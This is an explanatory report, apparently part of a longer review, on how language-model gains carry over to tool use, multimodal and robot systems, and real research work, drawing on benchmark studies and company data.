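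Three Qwen3 models were trained on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning, using a collection of 1,419 tools. On held-out requests for those tools, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 41.5%. Llama-4-Maverick, with 402 billion parameters and without this training, scored 30.6% in the best of four workflows. It scored 10.1% in the workflow that the small models used, so changing the software around the model roughly tripled its score.

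They then tested the models on four other collections without further training:

| Model | ToolBench G2 | Gorilla | CRAFT | TaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 0.9% | 5.5% | 44.8% | 5.8% |
| 8B, untrained | 11.2% | 8.0% | 53.4% | 55.3% |
| 1.7B, trained | 23.7% | 21.2% | 67.9% | 63.1% |
| 8B, trained | 25.8% | 29.9% | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, best workflow | 20.8% | 16.0% | 47.9% | 80.6% |

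The training helped on all four benchmarks. The trained 8B model beat Maverick on three but lost on TaskBench, where requests need several tools from unfamiliar fields. Zhou and colleagues think that splitting up such requests takes some knowledge of the field, whereas matching one step to a tool's description doesn't.

Training also shrank the benefit of a larger base model on three of the four collections. On ToolBench G2, the 8B model's lead over the 1.7B model fell from 10 points to 2. This resembles fine-tuning with plentiful data, where a better base model adds less. On Gorilla, the fourth collection, the lead grew from about 3 points to 9.

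Maverick dates from April 2025 and was never among the strongest agents, so a model that beats it may still trail frontier models. The test also measures only whether the model picks the right tools, not whether it can use them.

### Tools written by one model and used by another

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to write tools and to use them. The model received four solved puzzles of one type and wrote a Python function for solving others like them, along with a short description of the function's inputs. They rewarded the model if a copy of it, given only the description, could use the function to solve harder puzzles of the same type.

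The researchers trained it on 13 types of puzzle and tested it on 10 others. They also gave its tools to a much smaller model, LFM2.5-350M, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Model using the tools | Model that wrote the tools | Score on new puzzle types |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | No tools | 11.6% |
| 350M | Untrained 4B | 23.4% |
| 350M | Untrained 30B | 41.5% |
| 350M | Trained 4B | 42.9% |
| 30B | Untrained 30B (itself) | 71.9% |
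| 30B | Trained 4B | 74.5% |
| Trained 4B | Trained 4B (itself) | 79.9% |

Good tools nearly quadrupled the smallest model's score. The 30B model's gain looks much smaller, but its baseline already included tools it had written itself. Replacing the 30B model's tools with the trained 4B model's raises the small model's score by 1.4 points and the large model's by 2.6. Both gains are modest, and the larger is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 74.1% for what appears to be the same 30B set-up with its own tools.

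Across all 25 tasks, including the familiar puzzle types, the 4B model's tools raised the 30B model's score from 70.2% to 76.6%. About 1.5 of those 6.4 points come from one task, finding answers in very large tables, where the score rose from 0.7% to 38.8%. With the same kind of tool, the 350M model scored only 4.2% on that task, so a model needs some minimum ability before a good tool helps.

The 4B model also did better than the 30B model when both used the 4B model's tools, so on these puzzles training in tool use made up for a large difference in size. Some of that skill carried over to tools written by people. On a standard test of calling outside software, which played no part in the training, the 4B model improved from 45.1% to 48.6%. Among 8B models trained the same way, Qwen3 improved from 43.3% to 55.8% and Granite from 36.3% to 38.7%. Tam and colleagues trained nothing larger than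 8 billion parameters and leave open whether frontier models would gain as much.

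## How do gains in language models carry over to systems that handle images and control robots?

A text agent receives its task as text, which is what its language model was trained on. A system that works with photographs, blueprints or a robot's camera must also turn pixels into something the model can reason about, and a model that is better with text isn't necessarily better at that. A better language model therefore helps such a system more on tasks where the main difficulty is reasoning than on tasks where it is interpreting the image.

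### Two ways to build a model that sees

Developers commonly build a system that handles images by connecting an existing image encoder to the input of an existing language model, then training the combination on pictures paired with text. The image encoder is a network that cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.

With this design, a developer can swap in a better language model and repeat only the last stage of training. The new model may interpret the question more accurately, draw on more facts about the objects in the picture and reason better about the answer. But it can't recover detail that the encoder discarded. If the encoder produces the same numbers for a gauge that reads 40 and one that reads 45, no language model can tell them apart.

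The alternative is a *native* multimodal model, which is trained on text and images together from the start. It contains no separate language model to replace, so a developer who wants to use a better training recipe for language has to retrain the whole model. But text and images can share most of the parameters, and more compute or better training methods may improve how the model handles both.

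### Changing one part at a time

In *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues tested models that join an image encoder to a language model. Replacing the language model Llama 1 7B with Mistral 7B raised the average score on image benchmarks by 5.1 points when the encoder stayed the same. Replacing the encoder CLIP with the newer SigLIP raised it by 3.3 points when the language model stayed the same.

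Upgrading the language model made a larger difference than upgrading the image encoder, but it was also the larger upgrade. Mistral scored about 60% on MMLU and Llama 1 about 35%. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects, SigLIP scored 83% and CLIP 78%. A 5-point gain in encoder accuracy therefore produced about two-thirds as much improvement as a 25-point gain on MMLU. Points on the two tests aren't comparable, so this doesn't show which part is generally better to upgrade. The models are also small and several generations old.

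### The two designs at equal compute

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to test whether a separate image encoder is worth having. In their "early fusion" models, a single simple layer converts image patches to the same format as text, and one network processes both. Their "late fusion" models pass the image through an encoder first. They trained both kinds from scratch, rather than adding an encoder to a finished language model.

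Early fusion and late fusion performed about equally well for the same compute. In both designs, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.049, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Early fusion was slightly better at low compute, needed fewer parameters and trained faster. After fine-tuning, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on image questions with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion.

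In the early-fusion models, ten times the compute cut the loss on image captions by about 13% and the loss on plain text by about 9%. Native training is therefore at least one way for general progress to carry over to image tasks without anyone replacing a component.

In a separate experiment, Shukor and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch with one that started as a 1-billion-parameter language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed text and images, but it may need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures.

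Which route takes less training depends on whether a company already has a language model. If it does, starting from that model can save up to a trillion tokens of training. If it doesn't, it would first have to train one on 2 trillion tokens, and could instead get a similar result by training on both kinds of data together.

These results come from small images and from models with at most a few billion parameters, apart from one check at 8 billion. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives 256 patches. A blueprint ten times as wide and as high would give 25,600. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that early fusion may need new techniques for high-resolution images, which are common in professional work.

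### Reasoning limits and perception limits

Suppose a system answers a question about a picture correctly only if it reads the picture correctly and then reasons correctly. Its success rate is the product of the two probabilities. In this invented example, a new language model halves the reasoning errors on two tasks and leaves the reading unchanged:

| Task | Reads correctly | Reasons correctly, old and new | Succeeds, old and new |
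|---|---|---|---|
| Financial question about a clear chart | 95% | 50%, 75% | 48%, 71% |
| Counting birds in a photograph | 40% | 90%, 95% | 36%, 38% |

The same upgrade raises the score on the chart task by 24 points and on the counting task by 2. Even a perfect reasoner could count the birds correctly only 40% of the time.

Tests designed to isolate perception show that frontier models still have perceptual limits. *HumanSightBench* (2026) consists of visual questions that people find easy, excluding those that a model could answer from the text alone. With three attempts per question, the best result among eight models was 65.6% overall and 27.5% on counting.

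Recognising what a picture shows doesn't always improve with general ability either. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* covers WorldVQA, which tests recognition separately from reasoning. The best score in early 2026 was 47.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two newer and generally stronger models. This fits the ECI's residuals, where Gemini models did better than predicted on a test that uses images. Replacing one company's model with a better-ranked one from another could therefore make a system worse at recognising what images show, even if its reasoning improves.

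Each of these figures measures performance at one point in time. There is less evidence on how quickly basic perception is improving. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of 544 elementary text and image prompts, such as naming the colours of particular letters in a neon sign. Google says frontier models made significant progress on it in six months, but the announcement gives no scores.

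### Why looking again may not help

If a system misreads 5% of the labels on a screen and its errors are random, it will misread the same label twice in a row only 0.25% of the time, so it could catch most errors by reading each label twice. Rereading doesn't help if it misreads the same labels every time.

Real errors are closer to the second case. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studies agents that practise on text versions of a task and then use a vision model to read the screen. Two Qwen3-VL models misread the same screen elements across episodes far more often than chance would explain, and InternVL3-8B did so somewhat more often than chance. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model misread the same piece of text in two episodes, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time, compared with the 45.6% expected if errors were independent.

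Working in an agent loop helps with some kinds of visual error. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compares single answers with answers from an agent loop on 387 tasks, pooling four pairs of models and harnesses:

| Error | Single answer | Agent loop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 | −19% |
| Misread which way something faces | 117 | 93 | −21% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 | −23% |
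| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 | −1% |

An example of the last kind of error is thinking that a distant lamp post is standing on someone's head. The loop fixed 24% of these errors, but nearly as many new ones appeared. So neither more steps nor better reasoning can be relied on to correct a mistaken view of the scene.

### Long tasks that depend on images

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended its time-horizon method to other fields in July 2025. Horizons were growing at similar rates in most fields, but their lengths differed. They were about two minutes when an agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and an hour or more on many reasoning and coding benchmarks. A thirtyfold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, agents that work from the screen will stay about 20 months behind.

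*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer Google DeepMind benchmark with much longer visual tasks. The benchmark, called Multimodal Knowledge Agent, has 200 professional tasks from 83 occupations. Each task comes with 2 to 45 files, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams, X-rays and spreadsheets, and most require the agent to produce a report, presentation or other file. In one published example, the agent has to identify a city from an unlabelled map, combine building outlines with height and sunlight data, and rank the best council buildings for solar panels.

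Experts wrote about 71 pass-or-fail criteria per task. The headline score counts only the harder ones, which exclude any criterion that all four models in an older group passed in at least two of three runs. All the models ran in the same harness:

| Model | Harder criteria | All criteria | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 73.3% | 40.5 million | $35.28 |
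| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 71.9% | 7.1 million | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 71.0% | 20.0 million | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 69.3% | 2.4 million | $6.03 |

The differences among the top three are within statistical noise, but Carbon's lead over Astra is not. Astra was far ahead of Opus 5.5 on ShellBench, which is mainly text-based, but is slightly behind it here. Weaker perception could explain Astra's drop, but so could lower effort, since Astra used about a seventeenth as many tokens as Fable. Each model attempted each task only once.

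These scores can't update METR's two-minute horizon. Google says the tasks usually take experienced professionals 3 to 8 hours, as IT之家's *谷歌联合 Artificial Analysis 推出 MKA 基准测试* reports, but according to Singh and colleagues, those hours also include collecting the input files and writing the criteria. A score of 56.6% also means that the agent met that share of the harder criteria by weight, not that it finished 56.6% of the tasks correctly, so a score above 50% doesn't establish a horizon of several hours.

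### How much of the work needs sight?

Singh and colleagues tested this by removing the tool that lets Gemini 4 Carbon look at images. The agent could still extract text from files and write programs to analyse them. They ran the same test on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI:

| Effect of removing the image tool | MKA | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | −4.6 points | +0.1 points |
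| Output tokens | 1.40 times as many | 1.05 times as many |
| Turns | 1.28 times as many | 0.95 times as many |

The agent did as well on GDPval without visual input as with it, because the important information was in spreadsheets and machine-readable text. A model can therefore improve on GDPval through better language and coding alone, so a higher score is not evidence of better vision.

On MKA's harder criteria, the loss was 5.9 points, surprisingly small for tasks chosen because they need vision. Carbon partly made up for being unable to see images by writing code that measured shapes with image-processing software and printed parts of pictures as patterns of text characters it could read. On clean technical drawings, this recovered some of the main measurements but missed fine details, and it took 1.8 to 4.6 times the usual number of tokens and turns.

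The workarounds failed on photographs and medical images, and the score on the harder criteria fell by 34 to 72 points in the cases that Singh and colleagues describe. The average loss can be small even when some failures are this large. If one task in ten loses 50 points and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by only 5.

Better coding can therefore make up for weaker vision on some visual tasks, though at a higher cost. A company whose files are mostly clean drawings and charts will probably benefit from a better coding model, but one that inspects photographs of roads or circuit boards needs a model with better vision. Singh and colleagues removed the tool from only one model, though, and other models may depend on it more or less.

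### Training models to use visual tools

Reinforcement learning can also teach small open models when to edit a picture or search the web, as in *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In the MAT-Coding test, the model answers questions about pictures that are rotated, blurred or too dark, and it can write Python code to repair them. Answers are scored by their word overlap with the correct answer (F1, here out of 100).

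| Model | No tools | With Python | With Python and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 59.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.1 | 37.8 | 50.7 |

GPT-4o and Qwen score almost the same on the pictures without tools. Python adds 25 points for GPT-4o but only 6 for Qwen, so the scores without tools did not predict how much each model would benefit. Training then raised Qwen's score by another 13 points.

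After training, 98.5% of the coding steps ran without errors, but only 86% of the programs made the right kind of repair, and only 68% did for upside-down pictures. The model could write the code but sometimes misjudged what was wrong with the picture, so better coding would not have helped much.

The training rewarded a correct final answer and the presence of a code block, regardless of what the code contained. When Liu and colleagues instead rewarded code for resembling a reference program, the score fell to 28.4, below that of the untrained model. They think this rule penalized programs that worked but differed from the reference.

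In MAT-Search, the model answers questions that combine a picture with facts from the web. Giving the untrained model retrieved text lowered its average score:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Simple questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 67.4 | 39.6 | 53.5 |
| Retrieved text added | 59.1 | 42.4 | 50.8 |
| Trained to search | 71.8 | 55.8 | 63.8 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference from the added text. Scores fell only on the simple questions, which the model could often answer without help, and rose slightly on the hard ones. The overall drop was also small, from 70 correct out of 150 to 69 when counting only exact answers. On four text-only question sets, retrieved text raised the same model's average from 19.2 to 27.7. These results justify testing retrieval on visual questions before relying on it, but they don't show that it usually does harm.

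The training used only 20 examples of search, yet it raised the average on those text-only sets to 48.5. The search skills the model learned evidently did not depend on pictures.

The gains from training were similar on a newer model:

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.5 | 63.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3 | 70.4 | 8.1 |

The newer model kept 6.7 points of its 8.8-point lead, or about three-quarters. Training the older model helped about as much as replacing it with the newer one, and doing both helped more. But the replacement changed the whole model, including its size and its vision, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better language ability. With 150 questions, a 2-point difference between the gains could easily be due to chance.

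*Visual-RFT++* dates from November 2026, but its main results for Qwen2.5-VL had already appeared in *Visual Agentic Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper's claim that its trained 7-billion-parameter model surpasses GPT-4o holds only when GPT-4o has no tools. With the same search tool, GPT-4o scored 72.1 on MAT-Search, compared with 63.8 for the trained model.

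### Robot control

Many robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands. Developers usually start from a model that already handles text and images and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The original model can contribute language understanding, knowledge about objects and some ability to plan. But it has learned little from text about how hard to grip a wet glass or how a particular arm responds to a command.

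In another design, an agent decides what to do and a vision-language-action model carries out the movements. Google DeepMind tests this kind of agent with a safety benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. The agent has to refuse tasks that break operating rules, stop the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, avoid giving the action model tasks it can't do, and ask people for help when an instruction is unclear. A better language model could improve all these decisions without making the robot's movements more precise.

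The product rule for seeing and reasoning also applies here. If an agent chooses the right action 80% of the time and the robot carries it out successfully half the time, the task succeeds 40% of the time. An agent that always chose the right action would raise that only to 50%.

Upgrading the model can still make a large difference in simulation. In scores reported by Hindustan Times, replacing Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 more than doubled the result on RoboDojo. But the new model may also see better, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of improved language ability. A simulator also leaves out much of the friction, wear and sensor noise that affect a real robot.

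Data on physical action are harder to collect than text. People have already written trillions of words for other purposes, but someone has to operate a robot or build a simulation to produce movement data. Recordings from one robot arm may also be of limited use for another with different joints or a different gripper. If a robot's weakness is movement, more suitable recordings will help it more than the next language model will.

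## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a fixed rule for deciding whether the result is good enough, but at work the person asking may not know exactly what they want, and a result that looks finished may need hours of correction. AI companies have begun to publish how often agents finish tasks given to them by company staff, which is the most direct evidence on whether benchmark gains carry over to these conditions.

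### What OpenAI's staff delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are probably the least like benchmark tasks, so the results may overstate how often agents succeed.

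Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. An update on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), counts only tasks that agents finished on their own:

| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
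| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

OpenAI changed its method for the update, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the September and November figures don't form one series.

Agents still fail at most of these tasks, but they have improved about as much as one would expect from benchmarks. OpenAI's in-house version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At that pace, seven months add 9.6 points, so success on delegated tasks rose by 0.11 to 0.13 logits per index point. The corresponding figures on Epoch AI's scale are 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The comparison is rough, because the two indices use different benchmarks and better harnesses may have contributed, but it gives no sign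 that the gains are limited to benchmarks.

The larger uncertainty is whether staff delegated the same kinds of tasks in March and October. OpenAI warns that they may not have. Success depends heavily on the kind of task, as the OpenAI update and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) show:

| Task | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
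| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Between January and August, technical help and monitoring were among the uses that grew notably, and agents do both well. If a team delegates only two kinds of task, serving code and monitoring, and monitoring grows from 10% to 30% of the total, the team's overall success rate could rise from 30% to 41% without any improvement in the agents.

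The mix can also hide an improvement. OpenAI says staff increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. In this invented example, agents get much better at both kinds of task, but the total hardly moves:

| Kind of task | Share in March | Success in March | Share in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly specified | 90% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Loosely specified | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
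| All tasks | 100% | 37% | 100% | 39% |

Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026). The share is weighted by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It also depends on how willing staff are to delegate, so it can rise faster than the agents improve.

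### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real tasks an agent can do. He estimates from OpenAI's data that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, a figure he raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and tool errors. He estimates about 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google at the same success rate, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

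OpenAI agrees that there is a gap, and the disagreement is over what it means. According to Newsroom America, the company reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite.

The longest 80% horizon METR has measured is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's comparison reaches nine hours by extending the series with the rule of thumb that five ECI points double the horizon. Since 50% horizons are generally four to six times as long as 80% ones, nine hours at 80% would mean 36 to 54 hours at 50%, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Using the measured four hours shrinks the gaps to 15 and 27 times. That probably understates them, because newer models should have longer horizons than Mythos Preview.

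Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in how well the people doing the tasks know the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* timed people who didn't know the particular project, and a specialist who does may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would reduce Naam's 33 to about 3 and the more cautious 15 to 1.5. But it applies only if OpenAI's time estimates are for someone who knows the project, because estimates for a competent outsider would already resemble METR's times.

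Errors in the estimated task times also make the 80% horizon look shorter than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks that really take 15 minutes and on 40% of those that take four hours. If a fifth of the tasks labelled as 15 minutes really take four hours, the agent succeeds on 80% of that group, so its 80% horizon appears to be 15 minutes.

### Is the gap growing?

A constant gap would matter much less than a growing one. If both horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap corresponds to a constant lag of about 20 months. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show whether the lag is growing.

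The two groups of tasks in OpenAI's update allow a rough check from March to October. In the calculation below, we take their lengths to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month. For the last two rows, we assume that some tasks of every length are impossible, for example because the instructions are too unclear, and leave those tasks out.

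| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80%, if 10% of tasks are impossible | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 80%, if 20% of tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The time horizon at an 80% success rate grows as slowly as Naam's argument suggests, but at 50% it doubles every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks. The two rates differ because the curve of success rate against task length is shallower in October than in March, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's suite. Assuming the same slope for both months, which predicted METR's results better, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months at every success rate.

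Impossible tasks, like faulty tests on a benchmark, hide more of the progress as agents improve. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions. The rough calculation supports him on the level, since even 44 minutes is far below nine hours, but not on the growth rate, because allowing for a modest share of impossible tasks removes much of the slowdown.

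These figures only show how much the assumptions matter. The 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them, and a curve drawn through two points leaves no other data to test its fit. Results on short tasks would be better evidence. If agents kept failing on a fifth of clear, feasible 15-minute tasks while improving on four-hour ones, Naam would be right that reliability is growing slowly.

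Naam also compares OpenAI's data with the original "AI 2027" scenario, a 2025 forecast in which agents would by now complete tasks that take people months, and finds a gap of more than 100 times. This is good evidence against the scenario's timetable but weak evidence against METR's measurements, because METR never found agents completing tasks that long. As Naam acknowledges, "AI 2027" had warned that real-world times could differ substantially from benchmark times.

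In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had inferred short timelines from METR's time horizons and the ECI. Reusing the chart adds no independent support for Naam's figures.

### Work that a program can't grade

Work that passes a benchmark's tests isn't always usable. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR's *Notes* warns that readers who take benchmark scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without more human feedback or better prompting and tools.

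When maintainers reject some of the fixes that pass a benchmark's tests, the pass rate can misstate both the share of fixes that are usable and how much that share has grown. If an agent's pass rate rises from 60% to 80% and maintainers accept half of the passing fixes each time, the share of usable fixes rises from 30% to 40%. If they accept half at first but three-quarters later, it rises from 30% to 60%, a gain three times as large. Measuring how much of a benchmark gain reaches users therefore requires maintainers to judge fixes from both the old and the new model.

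METR tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America doesn't report the sample sizes or the human scores, so its account doesn't show how far the models fell short.

Models may have been improving even though the sample contained no useful designs. If 3% of an agent's designs were useful, a sample of 20 would contain none more than half the time. METR does see some progress in evaluation design, describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". But a design may meet a minimum standard and still not be one that METR would want to use.

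Progress on tasks such as choosing a research direction may be slower, because reinforcement learning works best with quick, automatic checks, and it can take months to find out whether a direction was worth choosing. Training on mathematics and code helps with these tasks only if the skills carry over.

OpenAI's interviews also suggest that judgement lags behind coding. Researchers complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop". According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights, and another said his own idea only worked well after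 Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts are too few to show how often ideas come from Codex, and it is often hard to tell who had an idea in a long conversation.

### From more activity to more results

OpenAI's staff use agents far more than they did in the spring. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. These figures measure how much work agents attempt. Spending can also rise when staff switch to a more expensive model, and an agent that makes no progress overnight still adds to the running time.

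Even when agents do useful work, the steps they don't speed up limit how much faster a project can go. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it eight times as fast. The project then takes 56% of its original time, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power for experiments may become a tighter limit.

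Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large effect, but the twofold lower bound is only a quarter of the eightfold increase in code.

An OpenAI survey of 101 research staff allows a similar estimate. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, a team at 60% strength with agents would match a full team without them, so each person would be 1.67 times as productive (1 / 0.6). This is far below the factor of about 12 that users of Anthropic's best internal model reported. The companies and questions differ, and OpenAI's question was hypothetical,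 so the gap is mainly evidence that such surveys can't settle much.

To avoid guessing about productivity, METR tried measuring results directly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 documented improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

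METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, including time spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that costs about $2,500. METR then let several models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and running the agent. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

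The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains were noise. Of the newer models, GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could be integrated in principle, but considered most of them minor adjustments. METR estimates the total human effort behind the project at about $250,000, far more than the budgets at which agents were competitive.

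METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, so these results don't show how well current models do. The agents also started from a recipe that people had already optimised heavily, where further gains are hard to find. They worked alone, whereas researchers usually choose the direction themselves and use agents to write code and run experiments. METR notes that a person who uses agents well should get more from a given budget than either would alone, although in some of its earlier studies people with AI did worse than people without it.

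Public discoveries include results from people and AI working together. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have sped them up. These records are a closer measure of useful output than counts of code, but they also depend on how many people are searching and how quickly others check the claims. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A count made on 6 October would have included the withdrawn results.
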